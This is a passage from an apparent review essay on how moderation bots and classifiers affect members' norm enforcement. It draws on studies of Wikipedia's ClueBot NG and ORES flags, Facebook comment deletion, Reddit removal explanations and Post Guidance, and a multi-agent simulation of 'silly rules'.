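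Other large studies, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, follow people whose posts an enforcer removed. These studies don't show whether those people, or anyone else, still report or criticise other people's violations.

If moderators with a bot do concentrate on subjective rules, that could also explain part of the difference Zhou and colleagues found between removals by bots and by people. Users whose posts a person removed may have withdrawn or broken the rules again because the decision seemed debatable, not because a person made it.

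Onlookers are a better guide to what the wider membership does. In the bystander study by Jhaver and colleagues, people who had been in threads with removal explanations later posted more. The researchers did not measure how members responded to violations, so the increase in posting does not show whether members corrected violations more often, less often or as often as before.

Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which participants used a simulated social media site at least twice a day for two days. They saw one user post a harassing comment to another and were told that a human, an AI or an unknown source had moderated it. Participants were more likely to question the AI's decision and its accountability when the comment was ambiguous, but they trusted all three moderators about equally when it was clearly harassment.

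Those results suggest one way automation could affect members' enforcement. People who doubt an AI's judgement of an ambiguous comment might step in themselves, or decide that reporting the comment to such a system is pointless. The experiment measured trust and accountability, so its results can't show which reaction people have. Both reactions would be strongest in ambiguous cases, where a community most needs its members to show what they think.

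Zhu and Song (2025), in *Users' perception of media content and content moderation*, examined what makes users accept the idea of reporting harmful comments to a platform, drawing partly on research into how people interact with machines. Willingness to report is closer to the question than trust is, but it doesn't show what people do when a bot arrives, because those who approve of reporting may still leave it to others.

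None of these studies compares how often members report, criticise or downvote visible violations before and after a community adopts a bot. The comparison is difficult partly because the records are incomplete. Reports are private, and AutoModerator can file its own, so a simple count of posts in the queue would mix its work with members'. A post's public score combines upvotes and downvotes, and a post that the bot removes immediately receives neither.

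Corrective replies are easier to study because they are public and researchers already have software that can recognise them. Nobody has yet applied that software to members' comments, so Kube and Traxler's tentative finding that students punished one another less under a central fine remains untested on Reddit. The increase in moderators' policing doesn't contradict that finding, because moderators hold a recognised position and control the bot, unlike ordinary members and the students in Bonn.

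## What did bots and prediction tools do to norm enforcement on Wikipedia?

Members' enforcement is easier to measure on Wikipedia than on Reddit, because editors enforce norms mainly by reverting changes, which restores an earlier version of the page and leaves a public record. When English Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism bot broke down in 2011, others took over its work, though more slowly. The harm to newcomers was clearer. Editors with fast tools rejected their work and rarely discussed it with them.

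### The bot, the queue and the watchers

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) reports that English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day, all of which go live without review. ClueBot NG, a volunteer-run bot, estimates how likely an edit is to be vandalism and undoes it if the score passes a threshold. By mid-2012 it was rejecting more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of five seconds (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*).

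When ClueBot NG reverts an edit, the revert appears in the page's history, and the bot normally posts a message to the edit's author. After egregious vandalism, it also files a request on a page where human administrators decide what to do about the account. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) describes how other bots clear the request once an administrator has decided.

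A subtler edit, such as a change to the year the bridge opened, would probably score too low for the bot to act. Software may still help editors find it. Huggle, a stand-alone program, shows them suspicious edits, starting with the most likely vandalism, and lets them approve or reject each one with one click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's own pages that undo an editor's changes and send a prewritten warning. RCFilters puts coloured flags beside suspicious edits in the list of recent changes and in watchlists, which cover only the pages an editor follows.

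An edit with a low score gets no flag, so an error such as a wrong year stays until a reader or someone watching the page notices it. The tools score edits differently. ClueBot NG has its own model, RCFilters relies on a service called ORES, and Huggle feeds the ORES score into its own model. All three leave the less certain cases to people.

The community controls most of this software. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns the servers, rarely decides what articles may contain. Volunteers write the tools, and each language edition approves its own bots. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page has an emergency button that lets any administrator stop the bot. This arrangement comes close to Ostrom's principle of accountable monitoring.

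Power over the tools is still uneven. Halfaker and Geiger point out that people with programming skills and spare time decided which kinds of work the software would support. Almost all the early tools came from or served "vandal fighters", who wanted to remove damage quickly, while tools for mentoring newcomers lagged well behind.

### Why good newcomers stopped staying

English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, and the number then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that editors were driving away newcomers by rejecting their work. Alternatively, the newcomers might have got worse, in which case more rejections would suggest that enforcement was working.

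The researchers and some volunteers read the first editing sessions of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without knowing the dates. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people causing damage for fun, people trying but failing to help, and people making valuable contributions. The researchers called the last two groups "desirable". The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level.

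Editors then became more likely to revert the desirable newcomers. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. Most of the rejected newcomers seemed to have misunderstood the community's norms.

Editors used none of these tools to revert desirable newcomers in 2006, but by 2010 the tools accounted for 40% of such reverts. People operated most of the tools. Bot developers had learned from early quarrels over bots to be careful with registered editors.

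The researchers then estimated how a revert affected a newcomer's odds of staying, controlling for when the person joined and how much they had edited. For desirable newcomers, a revert cut the odds of staying by about 39% (*β* = −0.50, where a coefficient *β* multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>*β*</sup>). If the revert was made with a tool, the remaining odds fell by about a further 88% (*β* = −2.16).

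The second estimate has a standard error of 1.086, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 99%. In a separate sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, a tool-made revert roughly halved the odds of staying, on top of the effect of the revert itself, and that estimate is much more precise. But this sample includes vandals, whose departure was welcome. Factors unrelated to reverts also made later newcomers less likely to stay, so rejection can explain only part of the decline.

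### Enforcement without conversation

A widely cited essay by Wikipedia editors recommends a cycle called "bold, revert, discuss", in which someone makes a change, another editor may undo it, and the two then settle the matter on the article's discussion page. Halfaker and colleagues looked at cases in which an established editor reverted someone who had registered less than 30 days earlier, and the newcomer posted on the discussion page within a week. They counted how often the established editor also posted there within the next seven days.

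| How the editor reverted the change | How often the editor replied |
|---|---|
| By hand | 67% at the 2005 peak, 56% in 2010 |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Rollback, a button for undoing edits in bulk | About 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |
| Through a bot | Never, because none of the major bots could reply |

In 2,250 cases, newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them.

Twinkle users replied nearly as often as people who worked by hand, so using a tool does not by itself stop editors from talking. Huggle's design may do more harm because it encourages users to judge edits as fast as possible. Huggle users may also have dealt with more blatant vandalism, which deserves no reply. The researchers reduced this problem by ignoring discussion posts reverted within 12 hours, but they couldn't eliminate it.

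A Huggle user who rejects an edit is imposing a peer sanction, so judging by the number of reverts, the community would appear to enforce its norms vigorously. But a newcomer whose edit is rejected learns little about the norm. Huggle users can only accept or reject an edit, while an editor working by hand might have fixed the newcomer's sentence or moved it to a better place. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that tools had encouraged editors to revert imperfect contributions they would once have rewritten.

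### Rules that newcomers could no longer change

During Wikipedia's years of growth, researchers cited it as a successful example of Ostrom's kind of self-government, because the people who followed its policies could also revise them. In 2005 the community introduced a formal process for proposing new rules. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year and 24 of 348 the next year. By 2011 they were making only 16 proposals a year, and the acceptance rate had settled at about 7.5%.

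Halfaker and colleagues also examined about 120,000 edits to pages of rules and advice. Over time, editors became more likely to reject changes to the official rules, especially changes by newer editors. Newer editors had more success changing essays, which give advice that nobody has to follow. "Bold, revert, discuss" is an essay, and it had little influence on people using a tool that made discussion unnecessary.

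An established encyclopedia may need fewer new rules, so a fall in proposals isn't necessarily a loss. The higher rejection rate for newer editors is more worrying, because they felt the enforcement most and had the least say in the rules.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of English Wikipedia, found that editors take less part in governance than they used to, particularly in discussion. The most active 1% have partly made up for the decline by doing more. The study describes this as a potential weakness in how editors work together, but does not attribute the decline to bots.

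### Did the tools cause the decline?

Rejections of desirable newcomers' edits rose most sharply between early 2006 and early 2007, when editors were only starting to use tools to revert them. Even in 2010, editors made 60% of these reverts without tools. Wikipedia was also under other pressures to enforce its rules more strictly. In 2006, co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors to put quality before quantity, and high-profile libel cases led the community to tighten its rules on biographies of living people.

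In *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018), Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated most of the analysis on 769 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. They found that the average wiki grew, levelled off and declined several years later, much as English Wikipedia had. Over time, newcomers also had more of their edits reverted and became less likely to keep editing, and the two trends were related.

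Halfaker and Geiger note that volunteers wrote most of the early tools for English Wikipedia. Most Wikia communities therefore probably had nothing like Huggle, but they too became less welcoming. This suggests that communities may turn against newcomers as they mature, even without advanced software. The University of Washington (2025) describes a similar pattern in Hill's later research, in which new content on successful sites of this kind typically declines gradually after five to seven years.

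The tools could still have made things worse on English Wikipedia by letting a few people reject newcomers' work faster than anyone could explain the rules to them. But the tools also protected articles, and Halfaker and colleagues acknowledged that without them, volunteers would have had to work much harder or accept lower quality.

### When ClueBot NG broke down

ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted promptly, but the bad ones were eventually reverted.

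The study's measure of speed distinguishes between bots, people using tools (whom Geiger (2013) calls "cyborgs"), and people working unaided. Without ClueBot NG, Wikipedia still had plenty of other software. Huggle kept directing people to suspicious edits, which may have made it much easier for them to take over the bot's work. A forum that relies on one filter has no other tool to help its members do this.

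This result is the closest field evidence on whether human enforcement survives automation, and it goes against the strongest form of the displacement prediction. If editors had come to see vandalism as the bot's job, much of it would have stayed up. The delay doesn't show that editors had become less willing to act, because the bot worked in seconds and reverts would have slowed without it even if people responded to each bad edit as quickly as before.

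Several things may explain why Wikipedia differed from the laboratory, where groups often cooperated less after losing an enforcer. ClueBot NG had been running for only a few months, although other bots had fought vandalism since 2006. Editors had also kept reverting the vandalism the bot missed, so they never stopped practising. And the laboratory games measured how much people contributed, while the breakdowns tested whether people would clean up after others.

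The breakdowns can't show whether editors would have done even more without bots. They also measure the community as a whole, so they can't show how many people did the extra work. A few hundred patrollers working longer hours could have produced the same result as thousands of editors each doing slightly more.

ClueBot NG has since become much less active without breaking down. Samwalton9-WMF (2023) asked why in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, a thread on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker. The bot made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day from September 2022 to June 2023. Its operator replied that the model and thresholds had not changed, but that a move to new servers in 2022 might have limited its capacity.

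Samwalton9-WMF wondered whether edits had improved or whether other defences had taken over, such as page protection, which restricts who can edit a page, and AbuseFilter, which can stop an edit before it is published. If AbuseFilter did take over some of the work, Wikipedia's enforcement has become less visible, because a blocked edit never appears in the page's history.

### What a flag does to an editor's judgement

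TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how much flags influence editors by studying RCFilters on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and RCFilters flags edits that score above certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold should be almost identical in quality, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold can be attributed to the flag. Nguyen and colleagues used the same method, regression discontinuity, on Reddit, with a bot's arrival date as the threshold.

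In simplified form, the model for edits within 0.03 of a threshold *c* is

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α*(score − *c*) + *τ* × *Flagged* + wiki effect,

where *P* is the probability that someone reverts the edit within 48 hours, and *Flagged* is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The term with *α* captures the gradual increase in reverts as scores rise, and *τ* is the jump that the flag causes. The full model also lets the slope change at the threshold. The researchers left out edits by bots and people's reverts of their own work.

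The table shows the model's estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Chance just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

A "maybe damaging" flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert. This seems to support the augmentation prediction, since the software led people to sanction more of the edits it flagged. But the flags may partly have shifted editors' attention away from edits just below the threshold. The researchers also compared sanctions before and after ORES arrived, but the rates varied too much over time to support a conclusion. It is therefore unclear whether editors enforced norms more overall or only on different edits.

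### Unregistered and new editors

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and patrollers have long treated unregistered editors with suspicion. Flags from ORES could reduce this bias by pointing out registered editors' bad edits. They could also reinforce it, because ORES is biased against unregistered editors too, even though the volunteers who labelled its training examples couldn't see who had made each edit.

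| Editor and flag | Chance of a revert without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered, "maybe damaging" | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered, "maybe damaging" | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered, "likely damaging" | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered, "likely damaging" | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered without a profile page, "maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered with a profile page, "maybe damaging" | 4.0% | 7.4% |

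Among edits with similar scores near the "maybe damaging" threshold, editors reverted unregistered people's edits almost three times as often as registered people's when there was no flag. With a flag, the ratio was about 1.3. Treatment became more equal because flagging led editors to revert registered people's edits more often, not because they reverted unregistered people's edits less often.

The result for new editors was the opposite. Most committed editors soon create a profile page, so a missing one suggests a newcomer. Editors reverted people without a profile page 1.4 times as often as people with one when there was no flag, and 2.4 times as often when there was a "maybe damaging" flag. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no such difference at the higher thresholds. They suggest that flags may replace some of the clues that patrollers rely on and strengthen others.

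Many edits flagged as "maybe damaging" come from well-meaning newcomers, the group that Halfaker and colleagues had found to be leaving Wikipedia. A community that adopts flags to be fairer to unregistered editors could therefore discourage registered newcomers.

### Sanctioning the sanctioners

Editors also have meta-norms about when a revert is justified. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite research by Piskorski and Gorbatâi showing how editors uphold these meta-norms by undoing one another's reverts. If a patroller reverts a useful correction to the article about the bridge, a third editor can restore it. This repairs the article and signals to the patroller that the revert was wrong.

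Following Piskorski and Gorbatâi, TeBlunthuis and colleagues called a revert "controversial" if somebody other than the original author or the reverter undid it. This measure relies on community members to judge which sanctions are unfair. It will miss unfair reverts that nobody else notices, which may be common on obscure pages.

Flags made third editors slightly less likely to undo reverts of unregistered editors. The share undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely damaging" threshold. The researchers found no effect on reverts of editors without profile pages. They take the small decline as evidence that flags help patrollers make fairer decisions. The decline may also occur because third editors can see the flags too and are less inclined to defend a flagged edit.

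Bots are harder to discipline. Editors undid about 16% of ClueBot NG's reverts in its early years and about 8% by June 2023. At the early rate, they undid between 240 and 400 reverts a day. Some of those reverts were correct, because vandals can restore their own vandalism. Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, puts the average for anti-vandalism bots across Wikipedia at about 10% and includes a plan to find out who was undoing their reverts. These figures aren't comparable with the 3% for human reverts, which counts only cases where a third person stepped in.

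Undoing a human patroller's revert may teach the patroller to be more careful, but undoing one of ClueBot NG's reverts restores the edit without changing how the bot judges later ones, because its operator believes that nobody has retrained the model since the community approved it. Members can change a bot's behaviour only by persuading its operators or getting an administrator to stop it. Their everyday sanctions therefore have less effect on automated enforcers than on human ones, even in a community that controls its own bots.

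### Automoderator

The task tracker lists nine Wikipedia communities with their own anti-vandalism bots, including the Spanish, French, Persian and Russian editions. Most of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions therefore have no such bot. The Wikimedia Foundation has developed Automoderator to revert likely vandalism automatically, so its paid staff are now responsible for software that volunteers used to write themselves.

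The tool uses a score for the risk that an edit is bad enough to revert. A threshold of 0.65 gives an error rate of about 10%, and a threshold of 0.87 about 1%, according to an analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator. The analysis uses the stricter threshold, with the caveat that each wiki may need its own. A small community that needs to keep its few newcomers might prefer a high threshold, even though its members would have to revert more vandalism themselves.

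The Foundation has also planned a study of how Automoderator affects human enforcement. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* describes comparing how many bad edits Automoderator reverts, and how many people revert by hand or with other tools, before and after Automoderator is introduced. The aim is to learn whether it reduces patrollers' workload.

The Foundation would count a lower workload as a success, but it could also mean that patrollers had lost interest. Suppose a wiki gets 100 bad edits a day and people revert 80 of them. Automoderator then reverts 50 before anyone else can. If people revert 40 of the remaining 50, they are still catching 80% of what is left, and the tool has only saved them work. If they revert 25, they are catching only half. Part of that drop might be because the remaining bad edits are harder to spot, so the Foundation would learn more if it also switched the tool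 off on some wikis for a few weeks, as happened to ClueBot NG by accident.

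## Do members still learn the norm when a machine enforces it?

Bots that can't discuss their decisions, like Wikipedia's, can still get people to follow rules. On Facebook and Reddit, people tend to break fewer rules after a machine deletes something they wrote. It is less clear whether they understand the rules any better, and researchers have barely tested whether members could uphold the rules without the machine.

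The roofer in the home-repair forum obeys the ban on advertising by not posting advertisements. To know the norm, the roofer must also understand that an advertisement disguised as a recommendation still counts as advertising and that other members object to it. To enforce the norm, the roofer must notice when someone else posts one and respond in a way that members think is fair.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes treats complying with norms and enforcing them as separate behaviours, with early enforcement building on early compliance. On her account, much enforcement is simple. People like familiar behaviour and dislike unexpected behaviour, so they are less friendly to someone who does something unusual. Heyes calls a third behaviour, expressing approval or disapproval in words, commentary.

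This theory suggests that filters could help. If members of the home-repair forum almost never see advertisements, one that gets past the filter may annoy them more. But being annoyed doesn't help them judge whether an unclear case breaks the rule or decide how to respond to it.

### What deletion did on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured how Facebook's violence classifier affected people's later behavior. They used 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote between June and August 2022. Like TeBlunthuis and colleagues in their Wikipedia study, they compared cases just above a threshold with cases just below it.

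On Facebook the threshold was "fuzzy", because user reports and other systems could override the score. Crossing it therefore raised the chance of deletion without making it certain. The method corrects for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold).

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 10% to 60% at the threshold, and commenters' later violations fall from an average of 0.30 to 0.25. Crossing the threshold changes whether a comment is deleted in only half of cases, so the estimated effect of a deletion is −0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations. The estimate applies to comments near the threshold, not to blatant threats that score far above it.

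A later violation here means a comment that Facebook went on to hide or delete. The table shows the main results.

| | Average just below the threshold | Change due to deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments: later violations | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| The same threads: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| First-time offenders: violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders: comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

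First-time offenders soon went back to commenting. After 28 days, the drop in their number of comments could have been due to chance, but they still had about 0.19 fewer violations. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had a similar drop in violations. In threads that already had more than 20 comments, deletion had no detectable effect.

In the shorter threads, violations fell almost as much when the researchers excluded whoever posted the deleted comment. Facebook gave the other participants no sign that the comment had ever existed, so they can't have learned from its deletion that threats are penalized or disapproved of. They probably behaved better because they had no threat to answer in kind. They also wrote fewer comments, so fewer could break the rules.

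People whose comments were deleted had a chance to learn from it, because Facebook told them that the comment went against its policy and asked whether they agreed. Their violations stayed down after their commenting had recovered, so they may have learned where the limit was. But the study counted only violations that Facebook caught, so they may instead have learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed.

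### Why hiding did nothing

Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects on its author and on the thread. This may be because authors didn't notice, since the study describes a warning for deleted comments but none for hidden ones. If so, the warning is what changed authors' behaviour, and a platform that hid comments without notice would protect readers but not teach commenters the norm.

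The study can't confirm this, because hiding and deletion differ in other ways. Facebook hides comments at a lower score, so the hidden comments were milder on average, and hiding might have a larger effect at a higher threshold. The study may also underestimate the effect of deletion, because most of the comparison comments just below the deletion threshold were hidden rather than left alone. To isolate the effect of the warning, Facebook would have to delete some comments without telling the people who wrote them.

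Justin Cheng, one of the three researchers, worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and Robert West's laboratory received gifts from Facebook. The team reported statistically insignificant results for hiding, which suggests that it didn't report only successes. Outsiders would still need Meta's cooperation to repeat the work, since they can't see the classifier's scores.

### When a person removes the comment

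*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied comment removal on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Its 43 active moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied in public with the reason and instructions for appealing, so onlookers could also learn from a removal.

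A person who has just written something abusive may calm down whether or not a moderator steps in. To separate the two, the researchers used the delay before moderators acted, which was more than two hours in about 40% of cases. Suppose a member insults someone at noon, comments again at one, has the insult removed at three and comments once more at four. The researchers compared the comments from one and four o'clock. They then made the same comparison for a similar member whose insult was still up at four, and subtracted the second change from the first:

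effect of removal = (after − before) − (matched member's after − matched member's before).

Removing a comment made its author's next comment less likely to break a rule, both in the same discussion and elsewhere in the subreddit. The researchers could not show that removal reduced swearing, earned commenters more upvotes or made them more persuasive. A simpler before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals did show such improvements, but the commenters might simply have calmed down.

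Moderators and Facebook's classifier thus had a similar effect on obedience. On ChangeMyView, the threat of a ban may explain some of the effect, since a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. The method also covers only one comment before and one after each removal, and only people who kept posting. People whose comments moderators removed left the subreddit at a somewhat higher rate than others.

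Research on a wider range of subreddits gives a more hopeful picture. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study in which Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu followed about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits. After having a post removed, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that earned more upvotes, and the change was larger if they received an explanation. They also seemed to learn from seeing that moderators had removed other people's posts. Reddit leaves a placeholder in place of a removed post, which gives onlookers a clue that Facebook's deletions don't. These are associations, and the people who stay after a removal may be those most willing to adapt.

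### Does it matter whether a bot explains?

Many people whose posts are removed don't know what they did wrong. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or bots had removed their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand the reason, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Someone who doesn't know which rule they broke can obey it only by guessing or by posting less.

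Members may not learn a norm from a vague automatic notice. A moderation practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells people only that their content violated its Community Guidelines.

*Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages about the norm, and both together in a laboratory public goods game. Punishment increased cooperation more when the punisher also stated the norm. A filter that removes posts without explanation is closer to punishment alone.

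A bot can state the norm as well as a person. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that removal explanations often taught users about a community's norms. Users who received one were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, though this doesn't prove the two are equally effective. Moderators may also choose to explain removals to the people they think will listen, which could account for some of the difference in later removals.

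Zhou and colleagues found that users complied more after a bot's explanation than after a person's, which seems to go further. But bots and people were often explaining different things. In the study, about 55% of the bots' explanations were about problems with the user's account, compared with about 15% of those from moderators' personal accounts. Common reasons for removal on Reddit include having too little karma or too new an account. A newcomer can fix such a problem by waiting, without learning anything about what the community values. Still, users complied more after a bot's explanation within every type of violation, so the difference in what was explained can't fully account for the result.

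The same study also found that giving reasons in an explanation was associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which the poster could easily correct. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful posts. A bot that sends everyone the same long paragraph may therefore work well for a missing tag but badly for an insult.

A public explanation also reaches onlookers, who posted more afterwards in the bystander study by Jhaver and colleagues, but it can embarrass the author. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run forums, one moderator preferred private notices so that people who make honest mistakes don't look foolish in front of everyone. A bot could inform onlookers without embarrassing the author by notifying the author privately and publishing a list of recent removals without names.

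### Rules that appear before the post

Software can also state a norm before anyone breaks it. J. Nathan Matias (2019) tested this in 2,190 discussions on r/science by randomly choosing which ones opened with an announcement of the community's rules. The announcement increased newcomers' participation by 70% and their compliance with the rules by about 8 percentage points. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, which describes the experiment, explains that such reminders also tell people who enforces the rules.

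Unlike a silent filter, an announcement tells newcomers what the community expects and that somebody cares enough to enforce it, which is part of what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation. Matias's results are also encouraging because participation and compliance rose together. Newcomers may have felt safer joining in once they knew the rules.

Reddit's Post Guidance goes further by checking a draft against the moderators' rules and telling its author which rule they are about to break. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* reports an experiment that randomly gave the tool to half of 97,616 people who began drafting a post in one of 33 subreddits. The experiment enrolled people between 24 July and 28 August 2023 and followed each of them for 28 days.

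| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts taken down | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up was 5.8% higher. Their posts also received about 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes. Those gains might shrink if everyone had the tool, because in the experiment better posts competed with ordinary ones for readers' attention.

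The trial gives mixed evidence on moderators' work. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts and comments by people with the tool, and members reported these people's posts 9.4% less often. Both changes leave moderators with less to review. But moderators themselves removed about as much as before, and among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more from those with the tool.

The researchers suspect that the tool stopped some people from breaking the rules and showed others how to get around them. A person who learns that a word triggers the tool can disguise it with punctuation, which also gets the post past AutoModerator and leaves it for a human to catch. Comparing only people who submitted posts is less reliable than the main experiment, because the tool affected who submitted.

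Post Guidance helped people follow the rules, but the trial didn't measure what they learned. Newcomers and experienced members benefited about equally. If the tool mainly taught the rules, newcomers should have gained more, since they had more to learn. It may work more like a spell checker, which corrects mistakes without making the writer a better speller. Switching the tool off for some users after a month and counting their mistakes would have tested this.

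Members reported fewer posts because there was less to object to, not because they became less willing to enforce norms. The experiment gave the tool to randomly chosen authors, and the same people read and reported posts from both groups. In subreddits with more than seven Post Guidance rules, though, reports rose relative to the other subreddits. The researchers suggest that the tool let through borderline posts that moderators accepted and members didn't. At least some members kept applying their own idea of the norm after software had approved a post.

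Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit during the study, and Reddit's staff helped some of the subreddits write their rules. Moderators also had to opt in, so ordinary subreddits might use the tool less well.

### Does enforcing a norm take practice?

Even if software taught all members the rules, they might still lose the ability to enforce them. Enforcement takes judgement about which violations matter, how sharply to respond and when to leave something to a moderator. People may acquire that judgement by enforcing the rules themselves and by watching others do so, and a filter that removes violations immediately gives them fewer chances to do either.

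Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested the part about watching others. They gave 314 people in Quebec short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing at a child's daycare. Participants rated how inappropriate each behaviour was and chose between doing nothing, gossiping about the person, avoiding them and making a cutting remark. At the start they chose to do nothing 73% of the time.

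Participants then guessed how earlier participants had reacted to 22 different situations and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that 15 of the 22 showed the same type of punishment. Participants then judged the original situations again. In the group that had mostly seen gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip over the other reactions rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in the other groups. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller.

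Participants' ratings of how wrong the behaviour was barely changed overall, but they became more willing to punish violations. This supports treating knowing a norm and enforcing it as separate, and it suggests that members could keep believing in a rule while losing the habit of defending it. The study didn't test that loss, because every group watched people punish. It was also brief, its participants reported imagined reactions, and 293 of them were women.

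The evidence that practice matters comes from a computer simulation. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) had artificial agents search for berries in a game. The agents used reinforcement learning: they began with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error which actions brought rewards. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so an agent that became ill had trouble working out which berry had caused it.

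The researchers compared three versions of this world:

1. With no taboo, agents had to discover the poison from its delayed effects.
2. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, other agents could punish anyone who ate it. The punishment came soon after the mistake, and agents learned to avoid the berry better.
3. With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish violations and to obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and they earned more overall.

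The second taboo was a "silly rule", since the forbidden berry was harmless. It helped because it gave agents more practice at enforcement, which they could then apply to the rule that mattered. The agents also learned to obey only after others had learned to punish, whereas Heyes proposes the opposite order for people.

Many communities have silly rules, such as requiring a question mark in every title. Breaking such a rule does almost no harm, and an obvious advertisement is easy to recognise, so new members can safely practise enforcement on both. Keyword filters also handle these cases best. If the simulation is a good guide, a forum that automates all of them would leave members to learn enforcement on hard cases, such as harassment or suspected AI writing. On r/AskHistorians, ordinary members' accusations of AI use were usually wrong.

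The comparison with people is limited because the agents had to learn from nothing what punishment was, while adults join a forum after a lifetime of correcting others and being corrected, and need to learn only how that community does it. In an earlier version of the research, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the silly rule improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning, which suggests that experienced enforcers need it less. The simulation also cannot show whether pointless rules would annoy people, as a stricter rule annoyed one writer on NoSleep.

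The simulation also added practice to a group that was still learning, whereas automation takes practice away from a group that may already know how to enforce. The Wikipedia editors who took over when ClueBot NG broke down had kept practising, but newcomers to a heavily filtered forum might never get any practice. The practice argument is therefore more plausible for newcomers than for established members, who would have to lose a skill they already have.

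A community persuaded by this argument could automate the removal of harmful posts and leave some harmless violations to members. AutoModerator's "report" action already allows this, since it leaves the post up. Members would see a missing question mark, for example, and could correct the author, though the forum would be slightly untidier.

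## Do people accept a machine's decision as readily as a person's?

When researchers vary only who supposedly made a moderation decision, people on average accept a machine's decision about as readily as a contractor's or an employee's. Whether they agree with the decision matters far more. There is less evidence on how machines compare with volunteer moderators, who belong to the communities they police.

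### What makes an authority seem fair

Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, studies why people obey courts and the police. Tyler's account of procedural justice holds that people judge a procedure separately from its result, and that they accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, describe four criteria that people use:

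- voice, a chance to give their views or explain their situation;
- neutrality, meaning that the authority applies its rules consistently, without favouritism, and explains them;
- respect, or courteous treatment;
- trustworthy motives, meaning that the authority seems sincerely concerned about the people it deals with.

People who think an authority meets these criteria tend to see it as legitimate and feel they ought to obey it. They then follow its rules voluntarily, not only to avoid penalties.

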